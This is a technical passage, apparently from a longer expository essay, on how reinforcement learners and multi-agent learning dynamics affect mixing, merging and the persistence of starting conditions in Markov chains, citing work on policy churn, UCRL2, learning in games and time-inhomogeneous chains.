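They also show that total variation can be too strict a measure of forgetting. In the simplest case of one example, the state is a number between 0 and 1, and each step halves it and then adds 0 or 1/2 with equal probability. In binary, this puts a random digit at the front and shifts the old digits one place to the right. The starting number's digits are never lost, so the total variation distance from the uniform distribution stays at 1 forever. But an observer with limited precision soon can no longer detect the starting number. A Wasserstein distance, which accounts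 for how far apart the numbers are, falls at least as fast as 2^−t. Brown and Rosenthal prove convergence in this weaker sense for adaptive processes, still with one target distribution for all settings.

### Learners rarely meet the conditions

A sampler's designer chooses its settings so that they all have the same stationary distribution. An agent's policies usually have different ones, because the point of learning is to spend more time in better states. When they differ, the theorem doesn't apply, even if the agent eventually stops learning.

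In the two-switch example, the earlier policy gets x on and then leaves it alone, and a mirror-image policy does the same for x off. Each mixes in two steps. But if a learner looks at x once, adopts the policy that preserves its current value, and never changes policy again, x keeps its starting value forever. This could not happen if the two policies shared a stationary distribution, because Roberts and Rosenthal prove that adaptation that ends after a finite time always preserves convergence, provided each setting converges. A less contrived learner could end up in the same position by luck, if early rewards led it to one of two equally good policies.

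Part of the coupling argument still holds when the policies have different stationary distributions. The frozen copy approaches the stationary distribution of whichever policy the learner held when the copy started. Late in the run, the distribution of the state is therefore close to an average of the policies' stationary distributions, weighted by how likely the learner is to hold each policy. The state then depends on the start of the run only through the policy, but that dependence may last indefinitely.

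Diminishing adaptation also poorly suits agents that are meant to keep learning. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines a continual problem as one in which the best agents never stop learning. For risk-aware agents in such problems, *Ergodic Risk Measures* (Rojas and Lee, 2025) requires that new observations influence behaviour infinitely often.

Neither requirement alone contradicts the theorem, because an agent can keep learning forever in ever smaller steps. The conflict comes when the steps don't shrink. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that agents should keep learning after deployment, gives the example of IDBD, a method that learns its own step size. The step size never converges to zero, so the agent never settles on one set of parameters. This is useful if the world may change, but it removes the guarantee that the coupling proof relies on.

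### How fast learned policies change

Measurements on one common family of agents show that even small parameter updates can change behaviour too quickly for a policy to stay roughly the same for many mixing times. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied agents that use a neural network to estimate the value of each action and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. For each state, they measured the total variation distance between the action probabilities before and after an update, then averaged over states from the agent's stored experience. For policies that always take the action with the highest estimate, this average is the fraction of states in which that action changes.

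In a typical run of DQN, a standard agent, on Atari games, a single update changed the preferred action in about 10% of states. Two quite different agents averaged about 9% and 6% across 15 games. Schaul and colleagues had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000. Over a full run of ten million updates, the preferred action in an average state changes about a million times. One of the agents updates its network every 16 frames, so within 1,000 frames the preferred action in an average state changes five or six times.

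Most of this change does not improve the policy. Late in training, when scores had stopped improving, the preferred action still changed in about 5% of states at each update. This churn persisted when the researchers trained the network on data from a fixed policy, so a shifting stream of experience is not its main cause. It dropped sharply when they replaced deep learning with a linear model. A deep network shares its parameters across states, so training on a small batch also changes its outputs for states outside the batch. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value and Policy Churn* (2024) describes how changes in the estimated values and in the policy then cause further changes in each other.

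These percentages are averages over states, but the theorem is about the largest change in any state. In each state, an agent that always takes its top action either keeps that action or switches to another. If the new action always leads to a different next state than the old one did, Dn is 1, even if only one state is affected. Diminishing adaptation would then require the probability that at least one state switches action to tend to zero, which is far from switching in 5% of states per update.

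Churn doesn't necessarily lengthen an agent's memory, though. A single deterministic policy in a nearly deterministic game produces a narrow range of experience, and a rapid succession of such policies produces a much wider one, as alternation does for the two switches. Schaul and colleagues found that agents often learned well without deliberate random actions as long as the policy churned. When they removed both the random actions and most of the churn, performance collapsed in most games. Copying the learned network to the acting one about every 1,000 updates preserved most of the benefit, so the agents churned far more than exploration required. The experiments measured actions and scores, so they don't show how quickly the games' states became independent of earlier ones.

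More recent measurements suggest that the problem eases as training goes on, at least for some algorithms. In *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling*, Park (2026) tracked the share of 2,048 recently visited states in which the preferred action changed between updates. Over ten Atari games, the share started high and fell as the policy settled, and Park describes the late phase as nearly stationary. Schaul and colleagues found a late decline in only one of their two agents, but Park used a different algorithm, so the figures are not directly comparable. A falling rate of change does not necessarily approach zero, but it does make a mixing time computed for the current policy a better approximation late in training than early on.

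### A learner that alternates for ever

Infrequent policy changes don't guarantee that a learner settles on one policy either. UCRL2, a standard algorithm for learning in an unknown MDP, keeps a set of all the MDPs that are plausible given its data and follows the policy with the highest average reward that any of them allows. It recomputes this policy only when the number of times it has tried some action in some state has doubled. With S states and A actions, it uses at most SA(log₂(T/SA) + 1) policies in T steps, a bound restated in *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (2019). For 10 states and 4 actions, the limit is 624 policies in the first million steps and rises by only 40 over the next million.

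Tarbouriech, Garcelon and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, describe a small environment in which UCRL2 alternates between two policies for ever. The agent has a real choice in only one state, where one of the two actions is better. Another state can never be reached from there, but the agent has almost no data about it. Some plausible MDP therefore always gives that state the maximum reward at every step for ever, and gives the agent a tiny probability of reaching it. In a long-run average, that tiny probability is enough to make an action attractive. The action with the higher imagined probability changes with how often the agent has tried each one. More experience doesn't correct the estimate, because the agent never visits the unreachable state. If the agent knows the rewards in advance, it settles on the better action after an initial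 period.

The environment in this example is fixed and contains no other agents, so only the learner makes the process non-stationary. The stretches between switches grow roughly in proportion to the time already spent on the action, and in a version with random transitions they soon exceed any fixed policy's mixing time. By the end of a long stretch, the state contains little information about the state in which the stretch began, but the distribution over states keeps shifting back and forth between the two policies' distributions. Even averages over the whole run may not converge. For example, if the actions alternate and each turn doubles the chosen action's count, one action's share of all choices so far oscillates forever between one half and two-thirds.

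This case depends on an unreachable state, but agents also return repeatedly to inferior policies in more general settings. Boone and Gaujal (2025), in *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes*, study algorithms that change policy rarely and whose average reward approaches the optimum in every environment of a given class. In environments they call explorative, every such algorithm abandons an optimal policy for exploration infinitely often, with probability 1, because it has to keep checking that apparently bad actions are still bad. The share of time it spends on those actions tends to zero, so late in learning the process usually resembles the Markov chain of the optimal policy.

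In a run of KLUCRL, a relative of UCRL2 that also waits for a count to double before changing policy, Boone and Gaujal found that the stretches of inferior play became longer as learning went on. They prove that with the doubling rule, the expected loss over the T steps after the start of exploration grows in proportion to T, however late in the run exploration begins. A rule that ends each policy's turn sooner reduces this to logarithmic growth in two broad classes of environment. The rule for changing policy can therefore determine how long a stretch of inferior play lasts, even when the environment and the available policies stay the same.

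## Other agents that adapt, and enlarging the state to include them

An agent's surroundings may contain other learners. Suppose two agents act in an environment with fixed rules, so that the probability P(s′|s,a1,a2) of the next state, given the current state and both actions, never changes. To find out what agent 1 faces at time t, average over agent 2's current policy π2,t:

Pt(s′|s,a1) = Σa2 π2,t(a2|s) P(s′|s,a1,a2).

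If agent 2 never learns, this average is fixed and agent 1 faces an ordinary MDP. If agent 2 learns, Pt changes at each update but P stays the same. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that an agent's expected reward can then change even when the game and the agent's own policy do not. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes such an environment as stationary in principle but non-stationary as each agent perceives it. It adds that the effect is stronger the less the agents know about each other's policies.

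### Two learners matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the sides match, and loses one if they differ. Let the state be the two sides shown in the previous round. If player 1 shows heads, the next state is two heads with probability q, where q is player 2's current probability of showing heads. The rules don't fix q, and it changes as player 2 learns.

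Let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose heads. Player 1's average payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), and player 2's is the negative of that. The only equilibrium is p = q = 1/2. Suppose each player continuously adjusts their own probability in the direction that raises their payoff. Then p changes at a rate proportional to 2q − 1, and q at a rate proportional to −(2p − 1). Player 1 shifts toward the side player 2 favours, while player 2 shifts away from the side player 1 favours, so the point (p, q) circles the equilibrium forever. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System*, show that a mass on a spring obeys the same equations. The distance from equilibrium stays constant, as the spring's energy does.

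If the players start at p = 0.7 and q = 0.5, player 1's chance of winning with heads is 0.5 at the start, 0.3 a quarter of the way around the circle, 0.5 at the halfway point and 0.7 after three quarters. If both players stopped learning at any of these points, each round would be independent of the one before and the mixing time would be a single step. While they learn, the sides shown in the first round still have no influence on later rounds, because these players respond to average payoffs and not to individual results. But their starting probabilities determine the size of the circle and their position on it at every later time. Over many circuits each player shows heads half the time, so a count of heads alone would not distinguish them from two fair coins.

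### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

Learning does not always settle into a regular cycle either. In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) studied two players who learn rock-paper-scissors by reinforcement. The frequency with which a player uses a move grows in proportion to that frequency and to how much better than average the move is doing. A tie gives ε to one player and −ε to the other, so one player's gain is always the other's loss.

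With ε = 0, the simulated strategies followed regular, nearly repeating paths. With larger ε, some paths became chaotic. Sato and colleagues tested for chaos using the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which a tiny difference between two starting points grows. They reported it for five starting points that differed only in how the first player split half of the total probability between paper and scissors. Three of the five led to chaos at ε = 0.25, and four did at ε = 0.5. At ε = 0.25, play was chaotic when the first player's initial probability of paper was 3%, but regular when it was 4%.

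The largest exponent they report is about 0.06 per unit of time, so a small error doubles roughly every 11 units. An observer who knows the starting strategies only approximately soon cannot predict the current ones. However, *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* notes that these players always stay at the same distance from equilibrium, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The process therefore preserves its starting distance from equilibrium indefinitely, even though an observer of limited precision loses most other information about its past.

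Regular behaviour seems to be rarer in games with more players. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) studied learning in games with randomly drawn payoffs and found fixed points, cycles and chaos. When players have many possible actions, the range of parameters for which learning converges to a stable fixed point shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows.

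### Putting the learners into the state

There is a simple reply to all this. The process looks non-stationary only because the state leaves out the learners, so put them in. Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, formalise the idea as an active Markov game. Let θ stand for the parameters of all the agents' policies, a for their joint action, and τ for the latest transition: the state, actions, rewards and next state. A learning rule U gives the probabilities of the new parameters θ′. The enlarged state (s, θ) then moves according to

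P(s′,θ′|s,θ) = Σa π(a|s;θ) P(s′|s,a) U(θ′|θ,τ).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on time, so this is a Markov chain with fixed rules. In matching pennies, the enlarged state includes p and q, and their circling follows from these fixed rules.

The reply also applies to an agent's own learning. In the earlier example of a learner that alternates between two fast policies, we can add a record of which policy is in use to the state. The rules then become fixed, but the chain splits into separate regimes. This explains why the past persists in that example, but it doesn't make the past fade.

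Kim and colleagues describe the long-run behaviour of an active Markov game with a stationary k-periodic distribution. This is a set of k distributions over environment states and policies that the process visits in turn, so the distribution at time t depends on the starting point and the remainder when t is divided by k. If k = 1, the distribution no longer changes, as when learning settles at a fixed point. Larger values of k describe cycles, and the limit of infinite k describes behaviour that never repeats.

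*Game-Theoretical Perspectives on Active Equilibria* (Kim, Riemer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with k = 2. Two friends want to attend the same concert, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If they go together, the friend who gets their favourite earns 2 and the other earns 1, and if they go separately, neither earns anything. If both follow the rule "after Bach together, choose Stravinsky, and after Stravinsky together, choose Bach", each earns 1.5 on average. As with the occupant who changes room at every step, the chain is periodic, so its ordinary mixing time is infinite even though the behaviour is very orderly.

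Some learners fit no finite k. When Sato and colleagues changed the payoffs for ties so that gains and losses no longer cancelled, the players cycled from rock to paper to scissors. Their stays near each move lengthened linearly with time, regularly in one version and irregularly in another, so the cycle had no period.

### Do agents gain by modelling other learners?

Kim and colleagues built FURTHER, an algorithm that predicts how other agents' policies will change and maximises its own long-run average reward. They compared it with LILI, which also models the other agents' learning but gives less weight to distant rewards, and MASAC, which assumes that the others' policies stay fixed. Each experiment used 20 random seeds.

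In one test, FURTHER played the concert game against a simple learner that initially favoured Stravinsky. FURTHER kept choosing Bach and earned nothing until the learner's estimate of Stravinsky fell and it switched to Bach, after which FURTHER earned 2 per round. LILI often chose Stravinsky instead and earned 1. In RoboSumo, where two simulated four-legged robots try to push each other out of a ring, FURTHER won 60.6% of the time against LILI and 63.9% against MASAC. A version of FURTHER for large groups also did better than LILI's equivalent in a battle between two teams of 25 agents.

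These results are good evidence that other agents' learning has a predictable long-run component worth modelling. They are weaker evidence about temporal distance, because the experiments measured rewards and not how long the starting state affects the enlarged process. All the experiments assumed k = 1. FURTHER's theory also covers its agent's own future learning, but optimising over that was computationally intractable, so the method looks for the best fixed policy instead.

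### When the enlarged chain mixes too slowly

Even when agents adapt by fixed rules, the influence of the starting state may fade slowly or never. Kim and colleagues show this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player receives −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. Against an opponent that learns but never experiments, the best long-run average an agent can achieve depends on the opponent's initial estimates. For some estimates, that average is only −2. The enlarged chain then has several regimes, and its mixing time is infinite.

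Random experimentation can connect the regimes, but crossing from one to another may take extremely long. Logit dynamics with two players and two options each is a model small enough to calculate exactly. At each step, one player chosen at random reconsiders and picks each option with probability proportional to e^(β × payoff), given the other player's current choice. When β = 0, the player picks either option with equal probability, and when β is large, the player almost always picks the best reply. The players remember only their current choices, so the model is a chain with four states.

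Suppose both players earn 1 when they choose the same option and 0 otherwise. Once they agree, the player who reconsiders keeps the shared option with probability 1/(1 + e^−β). This probability is also the eigenvalue of the slow variable, which records the option they have agreed on. The mixing time is 104 steps for β = 5, about 15,300 for β = 10 and about 336 million for β = 20, but the probability that the players agree no longer depends on the starting state after one step.

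*Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2010) proves that the mixing time grows exponentially with β for two-player coordination games in general. *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2012) finds similar exponential growth in potential games, where a single function gives every player's gain from switching strategies. If every player has a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do, the mixing time stays bounded however large β becomes. In the network games that Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues study, players arranged in a ring reach the stationary distribution much sooner than players who all interact with one another.

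For a coordination game with β = 20, then, the stationary distribution describes long-run behavior that a run may never reach. Over a few thousand steps, it is more accurate to treat the current convention as a fixed part of the environment. The convention is then a useful summary for the same reason that the room is in the two-room example.

### Memory that only grows

Kim and colleagues add noise to the learning rule, and let the noise fade over time, to remove the dependence on starting policies. The limiting distribution is then unique if the agents can get from any policy to any other and the environment can get from any state to any other.

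In the coordination game, whether the process forgets its starting convention depends on how quickly the noise fades. If β increases as ln t, where t is the step number, the total variation distance between runs that start from the two conventions is 1/(T + 1) after T steps, so the process does forget, though slowly. If β increases as 2 ln t, the distance never falls below 0.27. This fits a condition in one of Kim and colleagues' main examples of suitable learners, where the learners must try every action in every state infinitely often as they approach their final policies.

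A rule that changes with t also needs a clock in the enlarged state, and because a clock never returns to an earlier reading, the full enlarged chain has no stationary distribution. Stored experience has the same effect. In the published pseudocode for FURTHER, each agent adds a transition to its replay memory at every step and never removes one. The formal definition allows an update to depend only on the current parameters and the latest transition, so this memory would have to count as part of θ, and θ would never repeat. The problem can also arise with a single learner, as in UCRL2, where the learner's counts of its own actions only increase.

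Adding a clock to the state does little harm in itself. Two runs that begin at the same time always have the same clock reading, so the effect of other differences in their starting states can still fade. A complete log is worse because it also keeps a permanent record of how the run started. Practical systems often keep only the latest N transitions, which makes it possible to return to an earlier state but sets a minimum mixing time. Until N steps have passed, at least one original entry remains in the log, so two runs that began with different entries can still be told apart with certainty. With a million entries, the enlarged chain needs at least a million steps to mix, even if the effect of the environment's starting state fades in ten.

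### Parameters an agent cannot see

An agent inside the process usually can't write down the enlarged state, though an outside analyst may be able to. In FURTHER, each agent watches the others' actions and compresses its guess about their policies and learning into five or ten numbers, depending on the experiment. The RoboSumo agents cannot see their opponent's velocity or limb positions.

Lin and colleagues explain why direct access to another agent's policy would be of limited use. A neural policy can have millions of parameters, very different parameters can produce the same behaviour, and feeding one network's parameters into another takes too much computation to be practical. Inferring a policy from past behaviour is also difficult, because the policy drifts while the data accumulate and the other agent is itself modelling the agent that is trying to infer its policy. They instead write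 policies as source code that a large language model can read, and they tested this approach on coordination games and a small cooperative foraging task.

Chaos makes inference even harder because small errors in an estimate grow exponentially. Sato and colleagues expect that beyond about five dimensions, an agent would need an enormous amount of data to extrapolate its opponent's learning. FURTHER's results suggest that a rough summary can still be useful, at least against the opponents tested.

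Hidden parameters limit what an agent can calculate, but the mixing time still applies. An agent's current observation depends on the current enlarged state, so if the distribution of that state is within 1/4 of stationarity, the distribution of the observation is too. The enlarged chain's mixing time is an upper bound on the mixing time of any agent's observations, though often a very loose one.

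### What the slow variables describe

In matching pennies, the quantity that lasts forever is the distance of the players' strategies from equilibrium. An agent that searched its experience for whatever stays predictable would therefore find a property of itself and its opponent, rather than a fact about the coins or the payoffs. A different pair of learners would have no reason to find the same property. This is the same difficulty for the natural abstraction hypothesis as with the two switches.

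The objection is weaker when the learners are part of what one wants to understand. The side of the road on which a country drives is a fact about learners, as is the option two players have settled on, yet almost any newcomer would benefit from learning it. Unlike the circling of two players, a convention among many agents doesn't depend on the observer's own parameters, and others can observe it too. Enlarging the state doesn't distinguish these cases, because it treats a position in the environment, a social convention and an agent's private habits all as components of one state.

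The slow variables also depend on the learning rule, just as they depended on the policy when policies were fixed. Matching pennies shows how much:

| Learning rule | Long-run behaviour | What happens to information about the start |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous adjustment towards higher payoff | Circles the equilibrium | The circle's size and the position on it last for ever |
| The same adjustment in separate steps | Spirals outwards | The distance from equilibrium is no longer constant |
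| Noisy best reply (logit dynamics) | Moves among four states | Mixing time of 2 steps for any β above 0 |

Bailey and Piliouras prove that updating in discrete steps pushes the strategies towards the edge of the range of possible strategies. With a step size of 0.01, a circuit takes about 157 updates, and the distance from equilibrium grows by about 13% per circuit. Players who start at p = 0.7 and q = 0.5 reach an edge, where one of them always shows the same side, during the eighth circuit. A quantity that is conserved in the idealised model can therefore change in a program that implements it.

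The last row comes from a transition matrix in Auletta and colleagues' 2010 paper. As β grows, the noisy players also end up cycling in one direction. From two heads, player 2 switches to tails, then player 1 does, then player 2 switches back, and so on. But at any step, the next move happens with a probability of only about 1/2. This random timing destroys information about where the players began, whereas the smooth learners preserve it.

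The dynamics also depend on memory within the learning rule. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* reports that when learners gradually discount old experience, the conserved structure of the rock-paper-scissors game generally disappears, and cycles, irregular bursts or a different type of chaos can replace it. The paper on population games finds chaos without recurrence among learners with fixed step sizes. Averaged over time, these learners do worse than they would at equilibrium, whereas Sato and colleagues' players do just as well.

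### Stationary relative to a state

Whether a process is non-stationary depends on how its state is defined, because the same process can have changing rules under one choice of state and fixed rules under a larger one. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) applies this idea to games whose payoffs evolve in response to the players. It connects one class of these games to larger games with fixed payoffs, in which the changing environment becomes an additional player. It then proves that almost every run of a game in this class returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, a property called Poincaré recurrence.

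Fixed rules make such a theorem possible. The standard proof needs a system that preserves volume, whose law of motion does not change over time and whose paths stay bounded. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021) points out that earlier proofs for learners relied on the game being static. For games whose payoffs repeat on a fixed schedule, the paper uses a discrete-time version of the theorem. When such a game is observed only once per period, the same rule always carries the players from one observation to the next.

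Any process has fixed rules if its state is enlarged to include the time and everything that has happened so far, but such a state never recurs, so a mixing time for it is meaningless. Enlarging the state is informative when the additions are few and the larger process returns to earlier states, as with the four states of the noisy players or a clock that shows only whose turn it is. The learning rules must also stay fixed. If an engineer replaces an agent's learning algorithm halfway through a run, the enlarged chain's rules change too, unless the state is enlarged again to include the engineer.

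## Changing environments: forgetting without a stationary distribution

An environment can change regardless of what its agents learn or remember, as when doors wear out or the climate warms. Adding a clock to the state would make the transition rules fixed again, but the process would then have no stationary distribution. The alternative is to leave the clock out and let the transition matrix P_t vary with the step t. If the policy is fixed, P_t varies only because the environment does, though the mathematics is the same if both vary.

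As a process mixes, its distribution loses its dependence on the starting state (forgetting) and converges to a fixed distribution. These always happen together with a single irreducible and aperiodic transition matrix, but either can happen without the other when the matrices change over time.

### Merging and stability

Saloff-Coste and Zúñiga (2010), in *Merging and stability for time inhomogeneous finite Markov chains*, call this forgetting "merging". A sequence of matrices merges if, for every pair of starting distributions, applying the sequence to both makes the total variation distance between the resulting distributions tend to zero. An older name for this property is weak ergodicity.

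The merging time is the number of steps until the distance between any two starts is at most some tolerance ε. In a changing process it depends on when the count begins, so we can write it with the starting moment m as a subscript:

T_m(ε) = min { n : max over x, y of d_TV( P_{m+1}···P_{m+n}(x,·), P_{m+1}···P_{m+n}(y,·) ) ≤ ε }.

The definition compares two starts, so it needs no stationary distribution. Moumeni (2024) notes in *Quantitative Merging for Time Inhomogeneous Markov Chains in Non-Decreasing Environments* that for a fixed matrix it agrees with the mixing time up to a constant. In the two rooms, if the probability of changing rooms is a constant 0.01, the distance between the two starts after t steps is 0.98^t, twice the distance from stationarity. A tolerance of 1/2 gives the familiar 35 steps, and a tolerance of 1/4 gives 69.

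Saloff-Coste and Zúñiga replace the stationary distribution with a looser notion, c-stability. A distribution π is c-stable if, from some starting distribution, the probability of every state always stays between 1/c and c times its probability under π. With c = 1, π is stationary for every matrix in the sequence. A larger c lets the distribution move within these bounds.

The effect of the starting room can fade even if the occupant's location probabilities never settle. Suppose the sun heats one of the two rooms at a time and changes sides every 100 steps. At each step, an occupant of the sunny room stays there, and an occupant of the other room moves to the sunny one with probability 0.02. The sunny room is the same wherever the occupant started, so each step multiplies the difference between the location probabilities for the two starting rooms by 0.98. The merging time at tolerance 1/4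 is therefore 69 steps from any moment, but the probability of being in the left-hand room keeps swinging between 0.12 and 0.88.

| Two-room process | Does it forget the start? | Long-run distribution | Smallest c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes room with probability 0.01 | Yes | 1/2 in each room | 1 |
| Sun changes sides every 100 steps | Yes | Swings between 0.12 and 0.88 | About 4.3 |
| Each sunny period lasts twice as long as the one before | Yes | Swings ever closer to 0 and 1 | None |
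| Changes room with probability 1/(4t²) at step t | No | Settles at a value that depends on the start | 1 |

Saloff-Coste and Zúñiga (2010), in *Time Inhomogeneous Markov Chains with Wave-Like Behavior*, give a general way to construct processes whose distribution keeps moving. They start with one transition matrix and, at every step, relabel its states by applying the same permutation once more. Relabeling the process's states at the same pace turns it into a chain with one fixed matrix. If that chain mixes, the original process forgets its start, while its distribution travels around the states as a repeating wave. This always happens if the starting matrix is irreducible and gives every state some probability of staying put.

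Without that chance of staying put, the process can become confined to some of the states, even if each arrangement alone would keep it visiting all of them. In one of their examples, four states stand in a row. From state 2 or 3 the process moves to either neighbour with probability 1/2, from state 1 it stays or moves to 2, and from state 4 it must move to 3. On every other step, states 3 and 4 swap places in the row. A process in state 4 at an even time moves to 3, which is then at the end of the row, so it must go back to 4. The process eventually enters this loop from any starting state, so the sequence merges.

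The example also shows a limit of total variation as a measure of forgetting. Late in the run, the process has almost no chance of being in state 1 at an even time, but finding it there would prove that it had not started in state 4. The example therefore fails a stricter criterion, relative-sup merging, which requires the ratio between the probabilities from any two starts to approach 1 for every state.

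### A common place to land

Saloff-Coste and Zúñiga show that a simple condition guarantees merging. Suppose that at each step i there is some state that the process reaches from every state with probability at least ε_i. The sequence merges if the ε_i sum to infinity, even if that state is different at each step.

The proof is a coupling argument. Run two copies of the process from different starts. At step i, arrange for both to land in the common state together with probability ε_i, after which they share all their random draws and never separate. The probability that they have not met after n steps is at most

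(1 − ε_1)(1 − ε_2)···(1 − ε_n),

which tends to zero when the ε_i sum to infinity. This probability bounds the total variation distance between the two copies.

In a large environment, no state is reachable from everywhere in one step, but one can apply the condition to blocks of steps instead. Suppose that at every step the process can stay put or move along any link of a connected two-way network, each with probability at least 1/4. The network may change from step to step. With N states, the process then gets from any state to any other in a block of N steps with probability at least 4^−(N−1). This guarantees merging, but for 20 states the lower bound is only about 4 in a trillion. Saloff-Coste and Zúñiga warn that arguments of this kind usually give very poor estimates of the merging time.

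### A door that sticks more and more

Let the probability of changing room be p_t at step t, in either direction. Each step multiplies the difference between the two starts by 1 − 2p_t, so after n steps the difference is

(1 − 2p_1)(1 − 2p_2)···(1 − 2p_n).

Suppose first that p_t = 1/(4t). The sum of the p_t is infinite, so the condition above applies and the process forgets its starting room completely. The difference after n steps is close to 1/√(πn). The occupant changes rooms infinitely often, but only 3.6 times on average in the first million steps.

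If we count from a later step m, the difference after the nth step of the run is about √(m/n). It falls to 1/4 when n is about 16m, which is about 15m steps after m. The last column of the table shows the result of calculating as if p stayed at its value at step m.

| Counted from step | Probability of changing room at that step | Merging time (tolerance 1/4) | Merging time if the matrix stopped changing |
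|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 | 154 | 28 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 1,504 | 277 |
| 1,000 | 0.00025 | 15,004 | 2,772 |

A fixed number of steps therefore has less effect as the process ages. A hundred steps after step 10, the difference between the two rooms has fallen to 0.30, but a hundred steps after step 1,000 it is still 0.95. In this process, the ratio of two times measures their separation better than the number of steps between them, because any sixteenfold increase in the age of the process has about the same effect. The frozen calculation does not account for this, and its answer is too small by a factor of more than five.

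The coupling bound instead overestimates the difference, because it counts only one common landing place per step, while the occupant has a chance p_t of a common landing in each of the two rooms. The bound therefore falls only as the fourth root of m/n, and it takes about 255m further steps to guarantee a difference of at most 1/4.

Now suppose that p_t = 1/(4t²). The occupant changes room only 0.41 times on average in the whole infinite run, and the difference between the two starts tends to

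sin(π/√2)/(π/√2) ≈ 0.36.

About 36% of the initial difference therefore remains forever. An occupant who starts on the left has a long-run probability of 0.68 of being on the left, and one who starts on the right has a probability of 0.32. If a fair coin decides the starting room, the current room always retains about 0.09 bits of information about it. About 95% of any difference that exists after step 10 is permanent, and the merging time at tolerance 1/4 is infinite from every later moment. The distribution still settles down even though the starting room is never fully forgotten, which is the reverse of what happens in the sunny rooms.

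### Well-behaved matrices that merge slowly

A sequence of matrices can fail to merge even when each matrix would mix quickly on its own, as the example of alternating policies showed, but the matrices in that example differed sharply from each other. Saloff-Coste and Zúñiga (2011), in *Merging for Inhomogeneous Finite Markov Chains, Part II*, considered sequences of similar matrices. In their setting, N + 1 states lie in a row. At each step the process stays put or moves to a neighbour, each with probability between 1/4 and 3/4, and every matrix has a stationary distribution within a factor of four of uniform. If the same matrix is used at every step, the process forgets its starting state in about N² steps, up to a logarithmic factor. They asked whether every changing sequence of such matrices merges within a constant times N² steps.

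A sequence of transition matrices can forget slowly purely because of their order, even if each matrix looks fine when inspected on its own. *On random walk on growing graphs* (2016), by R. Huang, constructs sequences whose merging time grows exponentially with N, even when the probabilities of moving left, staying and moving right are all within an arbitrarily small ε of 1/3, apart from the adjustment needed at the ends, and every stationary distribution is within a factor of 1 ± ε of uniform.

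c-stability rules out such cases. Saloff-Coste and Zúñiga prove that a sequence of this kind does merge within a constant times N² if it is c-stable with respect to the uniform distribution, for a c that does not depend on N. It follows that Huang's sequences are not stable in this sense, even though each matrix's own stationary distribution is almost uniform. The difficulty is that c-stability concerns the distributions the process actually passes through, which are usually unknown. Saloff-Coste and Zúñiga themselves call the property hard to check.

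Moumeni replaces it with a condition on the environment that is easier to verify. Think of the states as places joined by corridors, and suppose that the process chooses a corridor with probability proportional to its width. The total width of the corridors at a place, suitably scaled, gives its stationary probability. If corridors only ever widen, then the distance between two starts x and y after t steps is at most

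½ · √(W_t/W_1) · (1/√π(x) + 1/√π(y)) · √(1 − γ_1) ··· √(1 − γ_t),

where W_t is the total width at step t, π is the stationary distribution of the first matrix, and γ_s measures how strongly the matrix at step s shrinks differences. Growth in total width weakens the bound, and if it is too fast the process may not merge at all.

The corridors in Huang's counterexample can all have widths between 1 and 2. If the widths could only rise within that range, the growth factor would never exceed √2, and the bound would give a merging time of order N² log N. When the widths fluctuate, merging can take exponential time. For the sticking door, whose two rooms always share the same stationary distribution, the bound is only √2 times the true difference, which is much tighter than the coupling bound.

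Merging can also slow down when the environment alternates between opposite effects. Suppose that a wind pushes a walker along a row of N places. A steady wind in either direction makes the walker forget its start in about N steps, because it soon reaches the downwind end. If the wind reverses at every step, the pushes largely cancel and the walker has to diffuse, which takes about N² steps. Saloff-Coste and Zúñiga use relative-sup distance for this comparison.

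### Cells that the process stops leaving

When a sequence does not merge, some trace of the start lasts forever. For a fixed matrix on finitely many states, it is a standard result that the process eventually leaves some states for good and ends up in one of several closed classes, which it cannot leave. A class may also divide into subsets that the process visits in rotation. The trace is therefore carried by which class the process ends up in and, if that class divides, by its position in the rotation.

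A similar result holds for changing matrices, without any assumptions about them. Andrei Kolmogorov began this work in 1936, and David Blackwell, Harry Cohn and Isaac Sonin completed it over the following sixty years. In *The Asymptotic Behaviour of a General Finite Nonhomogeneous Markov Chain* (1996), Sonin calls the result the Decomposition-Separation Theorem, credits Blackwell's 1945 paper with the breakthrough, and discusses the theorem's relation to Markov decision processes.

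Take any sequence of transition matrices on N states. The theorem guarantees that there is a number k, between 1 and N, and a partition of the states at each time n into cells S_n^0, S_n^1, …, S_n^k, with these properties:

- With probability 1, the process eventually enters one of the k sequences of cells numbered 1 to k and follows it for ever. The expected number of crossings between different sequences is finite.
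- The probability of being in cell 0, which holds the leftover states, tends to zero.
- Within each of the other cells, the relative probabilities of the states become independent of the start.

The sequence merges exactly when k = 1.

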